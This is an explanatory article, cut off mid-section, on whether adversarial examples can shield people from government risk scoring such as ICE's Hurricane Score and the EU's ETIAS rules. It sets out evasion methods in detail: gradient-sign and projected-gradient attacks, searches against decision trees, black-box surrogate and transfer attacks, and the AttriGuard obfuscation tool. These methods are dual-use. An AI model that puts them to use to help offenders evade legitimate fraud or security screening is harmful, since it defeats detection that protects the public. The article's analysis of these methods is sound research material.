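# Counter-machine-learning: whether adversarial examples can protect people from government risk scoring

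## Government risk scores and what protection from them would mean

Public bodies in many countries use statistical models to help decide whom to investigate, search, refuse or watch. Such a model uses information about a person to produce a risk score, which an agency uses to rank people or compare them with a cut-off. Counter-machine-learning is the practice of altering data so that a model of this kind gives a wrong answer. Its main tool is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. Security researchers usually study adversarial examples as a weakness to fix, but some have proposed that the scored person could alter the data the model classifies to escape a false accusation or keep something private.

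How much adversarial examples could protect someone from a government risk score depends on details of the scoring, such as which information it uses and whether the person has any control over that information.

### From past cases to a flag

To build a screening model, an agency takes past cases whose outcomes it knows and labels each one, for example "fraud found" or "no fraud found". Each case consists of features, the pieces of information the model takes as input, such as age, household size and number of missed appointments. A training algorithm adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's output matches the labels as closely as possible. Staff or software then enter the same features for a new person, and the model returns a risk score. The agency uses the scores to flag people, which means selecting them for investigation, refusal or extra checks. It can flag everyone above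 a threshold, or start with the highest scores and work down until its investigators have no time left. A caseworker may then review the file, or a computer system may act on the score without human review.

The labels can be misleading because they record what the agency found out. A fraudster whom nobody investigated appears in the training data as an honest claimant, and a group that investigators have always watched closely appears with more than its share of recorded offences.

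US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran a model with all of these parts from February 2019 until 2026. ICE supervises some noncitizens in the community while their cases proceed, and it used the model to predict which of them were likely to abscond. According to the *Hurricane Score* entry in the public AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, ICE staff built the model in-house and trained it on closed cases from the supervision programme. It was closely related to logistic regression, a decades-old method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. At each periodic review, an officer or analyst entered what ICE already knew about the person, and the model returned a score from 1 to 5. The officer could weigh that score with other factors when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision. The inputs included age and sex. In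 a letter reported by Fortune (2024), DHS's chief AI officer also listed the person's number of violations, their time in the programme, and whether they had a travel document.

Mackler (2026) points out in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that the model also took account of how much monitoring a person already had, so intensive supervision raised the score and a higher score could justify more supervision. DHS acknowledged that false positives might lead to stricter requirements for some people. It also said that the law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out any appeal. ICE had retired the score by July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), which quotes no official reason.

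### Why most flagged people can be innocent

A false positive is a person the agency flags even though they did nothing the model is meant to find. Even a fairly good model produces many false positives when the behavior it looks for is rare.

Suppose a model scores 10,000 people, of whom 200 (2%) are offenders. If it catches 80% of the offenders and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 innocent people, it flags 160 offenders and 490 innocent people, and misses 40 offenders. About 75% of the 650 people it flags are false positives.

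In general, if p is the share of offenders, d the share of offenders the model catches and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are false is (1 − p)f ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]. Keeping d at 80% and f at 5% and changing only p gives:

| Offenders among 10,000 people | Offenders flagged | Innocent people flagged | False positives as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
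| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 36% |
| 200 | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 98% |

In the example, an innocent person has a 5% chance of being flagged, while about 75% of the people flagged are innocent. The model can still be useful to the agency, because about 25% of the people it flags are offenders, compared with 2% of people picked at random. Whether 490 mistaken flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A second look at a form does less harm than a stopped benefit or a night in detention.

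If the agency flags everyone above a fixed threshold, an innocent person who lowers their score below it is no longer flagged, so the agency flags 649 people instead of 650. If the agency always investigates the top 650, the next person on the list takes their place and is probably innocent as well.

### Whom protection would protect

One of the 490 wants to avoid a false flag, and one of the 160 offenders wants to avoid detection. Someone else may not object to any fraud model and may only want to keep an agency from inferring a trait, such as their politics or sexuality. An accurate model harms that person, so counting false positives doesn't measure the harm.

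A protective alteration is a change that a scored person makes to data about themselves in order to change a model's output. To find one, a computer program needs the person's record, some knowledge of the model, and the output the person wants. It does not need information about whether the person did anything wrong, so the same technique can serve anyone who is scored.

The effect depends a good deal on who uses the technique. Suppose an alteration works for half of the people who would otherwise get a flag, and the agency doesn't react. If everyone in the example uses it, the agency flags 80 offenders and 245 innocent people, and false positives still make up 75% of the flags. If only innocent people use it, the share falls to 60%. If only offenders use it, the share rises to 86% and the agency catches half as many of them. Offenders have the stronger incentive to use it, since they face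 an 80% chance of a flag, while innocent people face a 5% chance and mostly don't know there is anything to prepare for.

These categories blur in real systems. Someone with a Hurricane Score of 5 had not absconded, so neither they nor ICE could say which group they belonged to, and stricter supervision might prevent the absconding that would have settled the question. Avoiding detection can also be a legitimate aim. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines camera, WiFi and checkpoint data and flags people as "risky" based on their behavioural patterns. Few people would object to a Uyghur family altering its record to avoid being flagged. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, uses the platform as one of its cases in arguing that citizens need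 technical means of resistance.

### What agencies use in late 2026

The United States publishes the most detail. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 238 uses of AI in DHS's January 2026 inventory, 55 of them classed as "high-impact". Law enforcement is the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Many of these tools match faces or translate speech and produce no risk score, and some produce scores that measure something other than risk. ELITE, which Palantir built for ICE, gives a person's address a "confidence score" that estimates how likely the address is to be correct. ImmigrationOS, ICE's operational platform, comes closer to risk scoring. Mackler describes it as combining government records with commercial data to help prioritise targets for enforcement.

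Other DHS systems use travel and financial records. According to DHS's 2017 *Privacy Impact Assessment Update*, the Automated Targeting System compares travellers and cargo with enforcement data using "risk-based scenarios". Inside the country, the Border Patrol uses licence plate cameras and an algorithm that flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Local police then pull the drivers over, often for something like speeding or a dangling air freshener, as PBS reported in November 2025. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* described Border Patrol units that analyse financial activity and pass the results to police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime. A spokesperson called this "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, but the phrase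 doesn't make clear whether the analysis is done by a trained model or a human analyst.

Sources sometimes disagree about which systems are still in use. Mackler, writing in August 2026, treats Asylum Text Analytics, which flagged asylum applications for extra scrutiny, as a current tool. An earlier analysis of the DHS inventory in Tech Policy Press found that DHS had shut it down by the end of 2024. The Tech Policy Press account is probably right, because it relies on DHS's own list, while Mackler draws on litigation records that go back to 2024. Mackler's point that the agency did not tell applicants when it flagged their applications is more useful to people being scored, because they can hardly alter their data to influence a model if they don't know it scored them.

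Federal policy requires testing, impact assessment and a way to appeal for high-impact uses of AI, meaning those whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. DHS does not classify several of its tools as high-impact because, it says, a human reviews the output first. In an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that reviewers cannot unsee an output and often have no independent way to check it. DHS has since loosened its rules further. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a new policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. The State Department also applies AI to the social media accounts of visa holders.

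Britain's Home Office uses or is testing a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases and another that gives marriages a red or green light according to whether they look like shams. Chiusi (2026) pieced this together from interviews and freedom-of-information requests for *Automated Discrimination*, written for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, though officials refused many of the requests on national security grounds. Chiusi also describes Cerberus, an obscure border programme supposed to pre-empt unknown threats.

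Intelligence agencies disclose even less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes from leaked documents, procurement notices and official speeches that these agencies can likely use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. This evidence doesn't support a firmer claim, and no outsider can list the features of any such model.

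The best-known cases of welfare fraud scoring are in the Netherlands. Barez and colleagues list SyRI, a national system for spotting likely benefit fraud, among the secret risk scores that escaped democratic control. A Dutch court halted it in 2020. The city of Rotterdam also ran its own model, and outsiders were later able to examine how it worked. Neither system is still in use, and they are poor evidence of how many welfare offices score claimants today.

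The European Union has published the rules for a system that it has not yet switched on. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require travellers from visa-exempt countries to apply online before they come. *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist*, a chapter of the 2018 regulation, defines the screening rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The algorithm compares each application with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemics. Those indicators combine a handful of facts from the form:

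- age range, sex and nationality
- country and city of residence
- level of education
- job group

Officials are to derive the underlying risks partly from statistics, such as unusually high rates of overstaying in a group of travellers, and to review them at least every six months. People write the indicators, whereas a training algorithm sets the weights in the Hurricane Score. The indicators may never be based on sex or age alone, or use information that reveals race, religion, political opinion or several other traits.

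That last rule is hard to reconcile with the list. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) reports that the system's fundamental rights board has named nationality and city of residence as prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race. The board's example is a traveller from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. Under the plan, staff in a member state must review every hit manually before approving or refusing the application. The European Commission has postponed the launch and set no new date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* (2026). A start before 2027 is unlikely, according to Travelextra's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026).

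ETIAS applicants will enter their own data, which people under ICE supervision did not do. But they cannot change their age, they would have to move to change their city, and listing a different job group without changing jobs would be a false statement to a government.

### The proposal to fight back with altered data

Many critics of these systems want governments to restrict or ban risk profiling. The people who propose adversarial methods mostly agree, and offer the methods for use in the meantime. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) credits several earlier advocates. In 2015, Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum wrote a guide to obfuscation, the deliberate production of misleading data. In 2020, Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed "protective optimization technologies", and Sauvik Das called for "subversive AI" designed around the people under surveillance.

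Smart distinguishes evasion, which changes the data a trained model is asked to classify, from poisoning, which changes the data a model learns from to make it worse or differently biased. Smart's example of evasion is a pair of glasses that researchers designed in 2016 to fool face recognition systems. For the Hurricane Score, evasion would mean changing what the officer enters at a person's next review, and poisoning would mean changing the closed cases on which ICE trained the model. A person has some influence over their own review but almost none over the training data, where their case is one among thousands. Smart warns that tools for evading face recognition typically lack strong guarantees, and thinks policy is often the more satisfactory answer, since a ban on a use of face recognition would make the glasses unnecessary.

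Barez and colleagues go furthest in making this a research programme. They ask for work on privacy protection, explanations that courts can rely on, and "adversarial user tooling". For the last of these, they propose phone software that scrambles faces in real time, methods for disguising patterns in network traffic, and wearable items that confuse sensors. The case for these tools is that governments hold so much more data and computing power that even a marginal tool can matter to an individual activist.

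They acknowledge that such tools shift the burden from institutions to individuals, that an arms race may normalise heavier surveillance, that disadvantaged people may benefit least, and that a tool may stop working when the agency updates its model. They answer the objection that the state will win any such race by arguing that even a partial loss of accuracy can make repression harder or create doubt in court, and they cite the email encryption program PGP and the anonymity network Tor as cheap tools that moved power towards citizens. PGP is a weak precedent, though, because its protection rests on mathematics that an eavesdropper cannot get round by retraining a model, whereas an altered face or record works only against models that make the mistake it exploits.

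Their remedies also don't match their examples of harm. They cite SyRI as a failure of democratic control, but every tool on their list works on faces, network traffic or sensor readings, whereas a welfare model uses administrative files that the agency holds.

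## How a small change to an input can change a classifier's answer

Researchers developed adversarial examples mainly on image classifiers, which receive a photograph as a long list of numbers. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel. A record in a benefits office holds far fewer. The search for an adversarial example has the same form in both cases, but the length of the list greatly affects what a small change can do.

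### The smallest change that works

Let x be the list of numbers that describes a person or a picture, and let F(x) be the class that the model assigns to it, such as "flag" or "no flag". Let d be a list of changes, one for each number in x. The search is then:

minimise ‖d‖ such that F(x + d) ≠ F(x)

The symbol ‖d‖ stands for the size of the change, so the task is to find the smallest change that produces a different answer. The altered input x + d must also be an input that could exist. For a photograph, this only means that no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white, but an official record must obey much stricter rules.

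In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give a wrong answer they had chosen in advance. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations, and for a large network the smallest change is too hard to compute exactly. They instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's error measured against the chosen answer. For every network they studied, they found misclassified altered images that people could barely tell from the originals. In one demonstration AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich".

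The result depends on how one measures the size of the change. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) uses four common measures: how many numbers changed, the total size of the changes, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, and the largest change to any single number. Image researchers mostly use the largest single change, because a photograph looks the same to a person if no pixel changes by more than a few shades. For a record, the number of changed fields is usually more relevant, because each change may require effort or a document from the person being scored.

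### Following the gradient

Trying changes at random is hopeless when there are thousands of numbers to adjust. A much faster method uses the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the input, how steeply the model's error would rise if that number rose slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

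x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered input, y is the correct class of x, θ is the model's weights, and L is its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, and ε is the size of the step. The formula slightly raises or lowers each pixel value, whichever increases the loss.

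A person being scored usually wants a lower score, whether or not it is wrong. If s(x) is the risk score, the equivalent step is x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x)), which moves each number in x in the direction that lowers the score.

The gradient at x describes the model only close to x, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

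xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

In this formula, xₜ is the input after t steps and α is the size of each step. Π stands for projection, which moves any number that a step carries past the permitted limit back to that limit. For small photographs the usual limit is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

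A search like this seems unlikely to get stuck at a poor result because of where it starts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran 100,000 searches from random starting points around each of five pictures per dataset. For a given picture, the searches ended with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, and researchers still use the method as a benchmark.

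Adversarial glasses and other physical objects are harder to design, because a camera records them from a different angle each time. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes the usual solution, which is to optimise the average result over many rotations, distances and other transformations. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from almost every angle.

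### Why the number of inputs matters

A linear model, such as logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each input moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and n is the number of inputs. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though each input still changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples.

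In an invented example, every weight is 0.1, every input runs from 0 to 1, and each input moves by 0.03, roughly the limit that image researchers use. Logistic regression turns a score z into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of about 0.405 gives a probability of 0.60.

| | Photograph with 3,072 pixel values | Record with 15 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the score | 0.03 × 0.1 × 3,072 = 9.2 | 0.03 × 0.1 × 15 = 0.045 |
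| A probability of 0.60 becomes | 0.00015 | 0.59 |
| Typical shift if each move goes up or down at random | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The same barely visible change moves the photograph's result from "probably yes" to odds of about 1 in 6,700, but has almost no effect on the record's. To get the record's score below 0.50, the scored person would have to change all 15 fields by 0.27, more than a quarter of their range, or move five fields from one end of the range to the other.

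The bottom row of the table shows why the direction of a change matters so much. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues saw this with handwritten digits. After they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a model still classified 51% of them correctly, whereas deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Real weights are not equal, so one answer can matter a great deal even in a short record. If a yes/no field has a weight of 2, changing that answer lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.17. Kantchelian and colleagues found a related effect when they compared two linear models: the one whose training concentrated the weight on fewer inputs was noticeably easier to fool. It can therefore be easy to change the result for a short record, but only through a substantial change, such as a different answer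 to a heavily weighted question. The scored person's chances then depend on whether their circumstances allow them to change that answer.

The one-step method is exact for logistic regression, and it is very effective when there are many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation that many small effects add up is less certain for neural networks. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict its main assumption, that a network behaves like a linear model between an input and its altered version. The network's response bent more often along the gradient direction than along a random one. Adding up many small effects is therefore enough to make a model vulnerable, but it doesn't explain every vulnerable model.

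### Why decision trees need a different search

Agencies often score people with decision trees, as Rotterdam did for its welfare claimants. A decision tree consists of yes/no questions, each about one feature, such as "more than three missed appointments?" Each path through the questions ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from many trees.

Someone who goes from seven missed appointments to six may keep the same score, because no tree has a threshold between those values. Going from four to three may change the score abruptly. The score is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, and the sign method cannot use it to choose a direction.

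Kantchelian and colleagues solved this with two other searches. The faster one tries every useful value of every feature, keeps the single change that moves the score furthest, and repeats until the answer flips. This is feasible because the thresholds divide each feature's range into a limited number of intervals, and every value within an interval gives the same score. The slower search, which is exact, translates the trees into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solves it with standard software. The programme can also include rules about valid inputs, such as that a form has exactly one of several boxes ticked.

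Finding the smallest change that alters a tree model's answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but the software worked on ordinary tree models. Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on 100 handwritten 2s and 6s that all seven classified correctly. The tree models were among the most accurate, but they took the smallest changes to fool, by all four measures of size. Each image had 784 pixels, so the results don't justify expecting the same fragility in models that use records with a few dozen fields. They do show that a model isn't safe just because it has no gradient.

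### Working without access to the model

All of these searches assume full knowledge of the model, including its weights or thresholds (white-box access). The person being scored usually can't see inside the model. They may know a few of the features and learn the outcome, but sometimes they don't even learn that a model scored them.

If a black-box model answers queries, a program can search by trial and error. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an evolutionary method that generates 22 candidate images, tests each on the classifiers, and generates the next 22 closer to the best ones. One search can run for up to 500 rounds, or 11,000 evaluations. A claimant who receives one decision a year can't run such a search, and each attempt would show the agency another version of their record.

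A surrogate model, a stand-in that imitates the hidden one, reduces the number of queries. *Adversarial Examples* sets out the procedure that Papernot and colleagues published in 2017:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as pictures of digits, and record the hidden model's answer to each.
2. Train a surrogate to reproduce those answers.
3. Generate new inputs by changing the existing ones in directions that make the output vary most, get the hidden model's answers to them, and retrain. Repeat this several times.
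4. Find adversarial examples for the surrogate with a gradient method and submit them to the hidden model.

The last step relies on transfer, which occurs when an input altered to fool one model also fools another. Papernot and colleagues tried the procedure on image classifiers from commercial cloud services, and up to 84% of their altered images were misclassified. The hidden model can even be a decision tree, because only the surrogate needs a gradient.

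Transfer is much less dependable than that figure suggests. In the first measurements, Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six handwritten-digit classifiers and tested them on the other five. Between 2% and 87% of the examples fooled the second classifier, depending on the pair. For two linear models that differed only in one training setting, the transfer rate was 87% in one direction and 12% in the other, partly because the examples that transferred more often contained larger changes.

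Rates like these are good enough for someone who sends thousands of spam emails and needs only a few to get through. A scored person has one record and usually can't test it before the agency scores it. Most individuals also can't build the surrogate, because it takes many records with the agency's decision on each. An advice centre or campaign group that pooled its clients' records and decisions might be able to build a rough one.

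### Training a model to resist altered inputs

The agency, or whoever supplies its model, can respond with adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs together with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d in S of L(θ, x + d, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that move no pixel value by more than 8/255, and the average is over the training examples. The inner part finds the permitted change to each example that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the changed examples. In practice, the computer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of training data and then trains on the results.

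Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of this training on handwritten digits, using the one-step method. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues showed that a network trained on one-step changes can still have no resistance to searches that take several steps, so their own method trains on changes found in several steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 45.8% of altered images correctly.

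They also measured how much the searcher's knowledge matters. Altered images brought accuracy down to:

- 45.8% with full access to the network
- 64.2% when they came from a separate copy that had also had adversarial training
- 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training

The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, so the ordinary copy was close to useless as a surrogate. Someone who builds an ordinary surrogate without knowing that the agency has hardened its model could find that almost none of their adversarial examples work against it.

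Hardening a classifier requires more computation and normally lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that the usual ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored about eight points lower on unaltered photographs than the 95.2% it would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with exactly the same design existed, the hardened models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the type of change.

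In government scoring, part of the harm from hardening would fall on innocent people. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, if hardening raised the share of innocent people wrongly flagged from 5% to 6%, the agency would flag 98 more innocent people.

It is unclear whether hardening a typical scoring model would reduce its accuracy that much, because most of this evidence comes from neural networks and photographs. For a linear score, the largest possible shift is always ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Designers can therefore harden the score only by shrinking the weights, which makes it separate people less sharply.

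Kantchelian and colleagues added more than 11 million altered images to a tree model's training data, and its error rate on unaltered images fell from 0.25% to 0.20%. This hardened model was the most difficult of those tested to fool by changing a few pixels, and an exact search for the smallest such change hadn't finished after a day. But the model became easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels. An agency that hardens its model against one kind of change can therefore make it more vulnerable to another.

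### How well image classifiers resist in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Bunzel's July 2026 survey lists the top-ranked classifiers for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in ten and a hundred classes) and up to 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

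| Dataset | Leader's accuracy on ordinary images | Leader's accuracy on altered images | Best ordinary model, on ordinary images | Share of the leader's correct answers that alteration overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 21% |

The last column follows from each leader's two accuracy figures. All three leaders use the technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small fluctuations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained model. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

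Classifiers have improved slowly since 2017. The best accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images rose from about 46% to 71%, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 with 300 million computer-generated training images. They estimated that further scaling would level off near 90%, and that matching people this way would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. People scored only about 90% on the altered images because roughly one in ten had changed so much that the original label, such as "horse", no longer fitted. Some of the classifiers' remaining errors are therefore hardly errors.

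*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, November 2026) adds random noise to the image before every prediction and trains small extra components to handle the noise. The gradient then points in a nearly unrelated direction each time, so anyone searching for an adversarial example has to average over many noisy runs. A modest network correctly classified 76.1% of altered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.0% with adversarial training alone.

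The figure isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard, because AutoAttack uses a different mix of searches for randomised models. Earlier defences that only obscured the gradient often failed once researchers adapted their searches. Ye and colleagues therefore gave the search full knowledge of the system, but a version without the final image filter kept losing accuracy as the search averaged over more runs. At least some of the resistance comes from making the search need more computation. An agency would have another reason to hesitate to use this method on records, because two people with identical files could get different answers.

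High scores on these tests show resistance only to the permitted changes. The glasses from 2016 exceed the limit because they completely replace part of the image, as does a sticker that made a classifier label a banana as a toaster. Hardened models also don't classify images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of hardened ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched an individual's choice about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched that person's choice about 86% of the time. Hardened models still make mistakes that a scored person might exploit, although an agency can retrain on altered photographs once it has collected enough of them.

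## Disguising traits in likes, ratings and writing

Someone's ratings of thousands of apps, or their likes across a social network, form a longer list of values than a small digital photograph does. The person can also edit most of that list at any time, which they can't do with a benefits file. Protective alterations should therefore be most likely to work on this kind of data, and privacy researchers have been trying them on it since at least 2018, mostly to guard against companies. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook likes to infer people's age, sex, politics and religion.

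### How AttriGuard hides a city

Jia and Gong (2018) describe AttriGuard, a tool that hides one trait by changing a few entries in a person's public data. In their experiment, the trait is the person's home city and the data are their ratings of apps on Google Play. An observer tries to infer the city by training a classifier on users who publish both, then applying it to users who publish only their ratings.

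AttriGuard runs on the user's side, for instance as a browser extension, and changes the ratings before the observer sees them. It has no access to the observer's classifier. By design it doesn't know the user's city either, because anyone who broke into a tool that held everybody's city would learn them all at once. It works in four steps:

1. It writes the user's ratings as a list x of 10,000 numbers, one per app: 0 if the user hasn't rated the app, and 0.2 to 1.0 for one to five stars.
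2. It trains a surrogate model C on users who publish both their ratings and their city.
3. For each of 25 cities, it searches for the smallest change that makes the surrogate name that city.
4. It draws one of the 25 changes at random and applies it.

For city i, the search in step 3 is:

minimise ‖r‖₀ such that C(x + r) = i

Here r is the list of changes, and ‖r‖₀ is the number of ratings changed. The search changes one rating at a time. For each app, it multiplies the gradient of the surrogate's confidence in city i by how far the rating can still move. It changes the rating of the app with the best result and repeats until the surrogate predicts city i. In the experiments, every change went to the end of the scale, so the tool either gave an app five stars or deleted its rating. Users can restrict the tool to changing ratings they have already given or to adding new ones. If the surrogate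 already predicts city i, no ratings need to change.

The random draw makes up for not knowing the real city. The tool can't steer away from a city it doesn't know, and steering everyone towards the same city would cost some users too many changes. So it chooses the probabilities of the draw by solving a second problem:

minimise Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ Mᵢ) such that Σ Mᵢ‖rᵢ‖₀ ≤ β

Mᵢ is the probability of applying the change for city i, and pᵢ is the probability the tool would use if changes cost nothing. Jia and Gong usually set pᵢ to the share of users who live in city i, so that the observer would do no better than someone guessing from population figures. The first sum measures how far M is from p. The number β is the limit on lost usefulness, expressed as how many ratings the user will accept changing on average. The solution is:

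Mᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (μ‖rᵢ‖₀ + λ)

The constants μ and λ make the probabilities add up to 1 and keep the average within the limit. A disguise that needs many changes therefore comes up less often than its target.

Suppose there are only two cities, each with a target probability of one half. The surrogate already places the user in the first, and it would take four changed ratings to place them in the second. If the user accepts two changes on average, the tool can make all four changes half the time, which meets the targets. If they accept only one on average, it can make the four changes a quarter of the time and otherwise leave the ratings alone. The protection is therefore an average, and a particular user's ratings may go unchanged, leaving that user exposed.

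### What four changed ratings achieved

Jia and Gong used data on 16,238 people who had rated 23.2 apps each on average and had listed a city on their Google+ profile. They trained classifiers on 90% of these people and tested them on the rest. An observer who always guessed the most common city was right 10% of the time. Without protection, logistic regression named the right city for 43% of the test users, a neural network for 39%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for 44%.

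With a limit of three to four changed ratings on average, several of the classifiers were less accurate than the 10% guess. The surrogate was a logistic regression, so the alterations had to transfer to the other types of model. They also worked when the surrogate and the observer's neural network were trained on entirely different users. In that test, the network was right less than 15% of the time at a limit of four changes.

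Four changes are few in a list of 10,000 apps, but they equal about a sixth of the ratings an average user in this group had given. Adding ratings worked better than altering old ones, since people leave nearly all apps unrated. Four older methods needed considerably more changes for the same drop in accuracy, and those changes did more damage to users' app recommendations.

Ratings also had to be whole stars. A search method that Carlini and Wagner developed for images often found changes that stopped working once Jia and Gong rounded them. It succeeded for 71% to 75% of the target cities, compared with 100% for AttriGuard's own search.

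An observer who knows about the tool can adapt. Jia and Gong tried three kinds of hardened classifier, including one adversarially trained on AttriGuard's own alterations, but none helped the observer much. They also tried cleaning the ratings first, by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most of what people rate and discarding whatever doesn't fit. This also discarded real information, which cut accuracy on unprotected users to 27%. But accuracy with cleaning fell the least as the number of changes grew, and beyond three changes only the random forest did better. The random forest result is more worrying for people being scored, because agencies often use tree models.

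Jia and Gong concede that there may be a better way to detect the changes, that more robust classifiers might force users to accept more changes, and that an observer could exploit links between several traits. They also tested only a single release of data, and someone who had saved an earlier copy of the ratings could find the changes by comparing the two versions. In their 2019 chapter, they expect an arms race and suggest designing each change against several surrogate classifiers at once to make it more likely to transfer.

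### Protective optimization technologies

AttriGuard fits a broader framework, which Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, circulated two years before its formal publication. They call a tool a protective optimization technology if the people whom a system affects can use it from outside, without the operator's cooperation, to reduce the harm. The general problem has two levels:

choose x′ to make the cost C(x → x′) small and the benefit B(θ\*) large, where θ\* is the θ that maximises U(x′, θ)

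At the inner level, the operator takes whatever inputs x′ arrive and picks the settings θ that serve its own goal U. At the outer level, the people affected look for small changes to the inputs that lead the operator to pick settings that are good for them. In AttriGuard's case, the size of the change is the number of ratings changed, and the benefit is a wrong guess about the user's city. There is no inner level, because the observer has already trained the classifier.

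One of Kulynych and colleagues' two worked cases concerns Leonia, a New Jersey town next to a bridge into New York City. When the highway is slow, the navigation app Waze sends drivers through Leonia's streets. The town once closed its streets to outsiders, which turned out to be illegal. Kulynych and colleagues asked which streets the town should slow down, with speed bumps, stop signs or lower limits, so that the detour never looks faster than the highway. They modelled the town as 251 junctions joined by 661 stretches of road, and used standard optimisation software to find the cheapest set of streets to slow.

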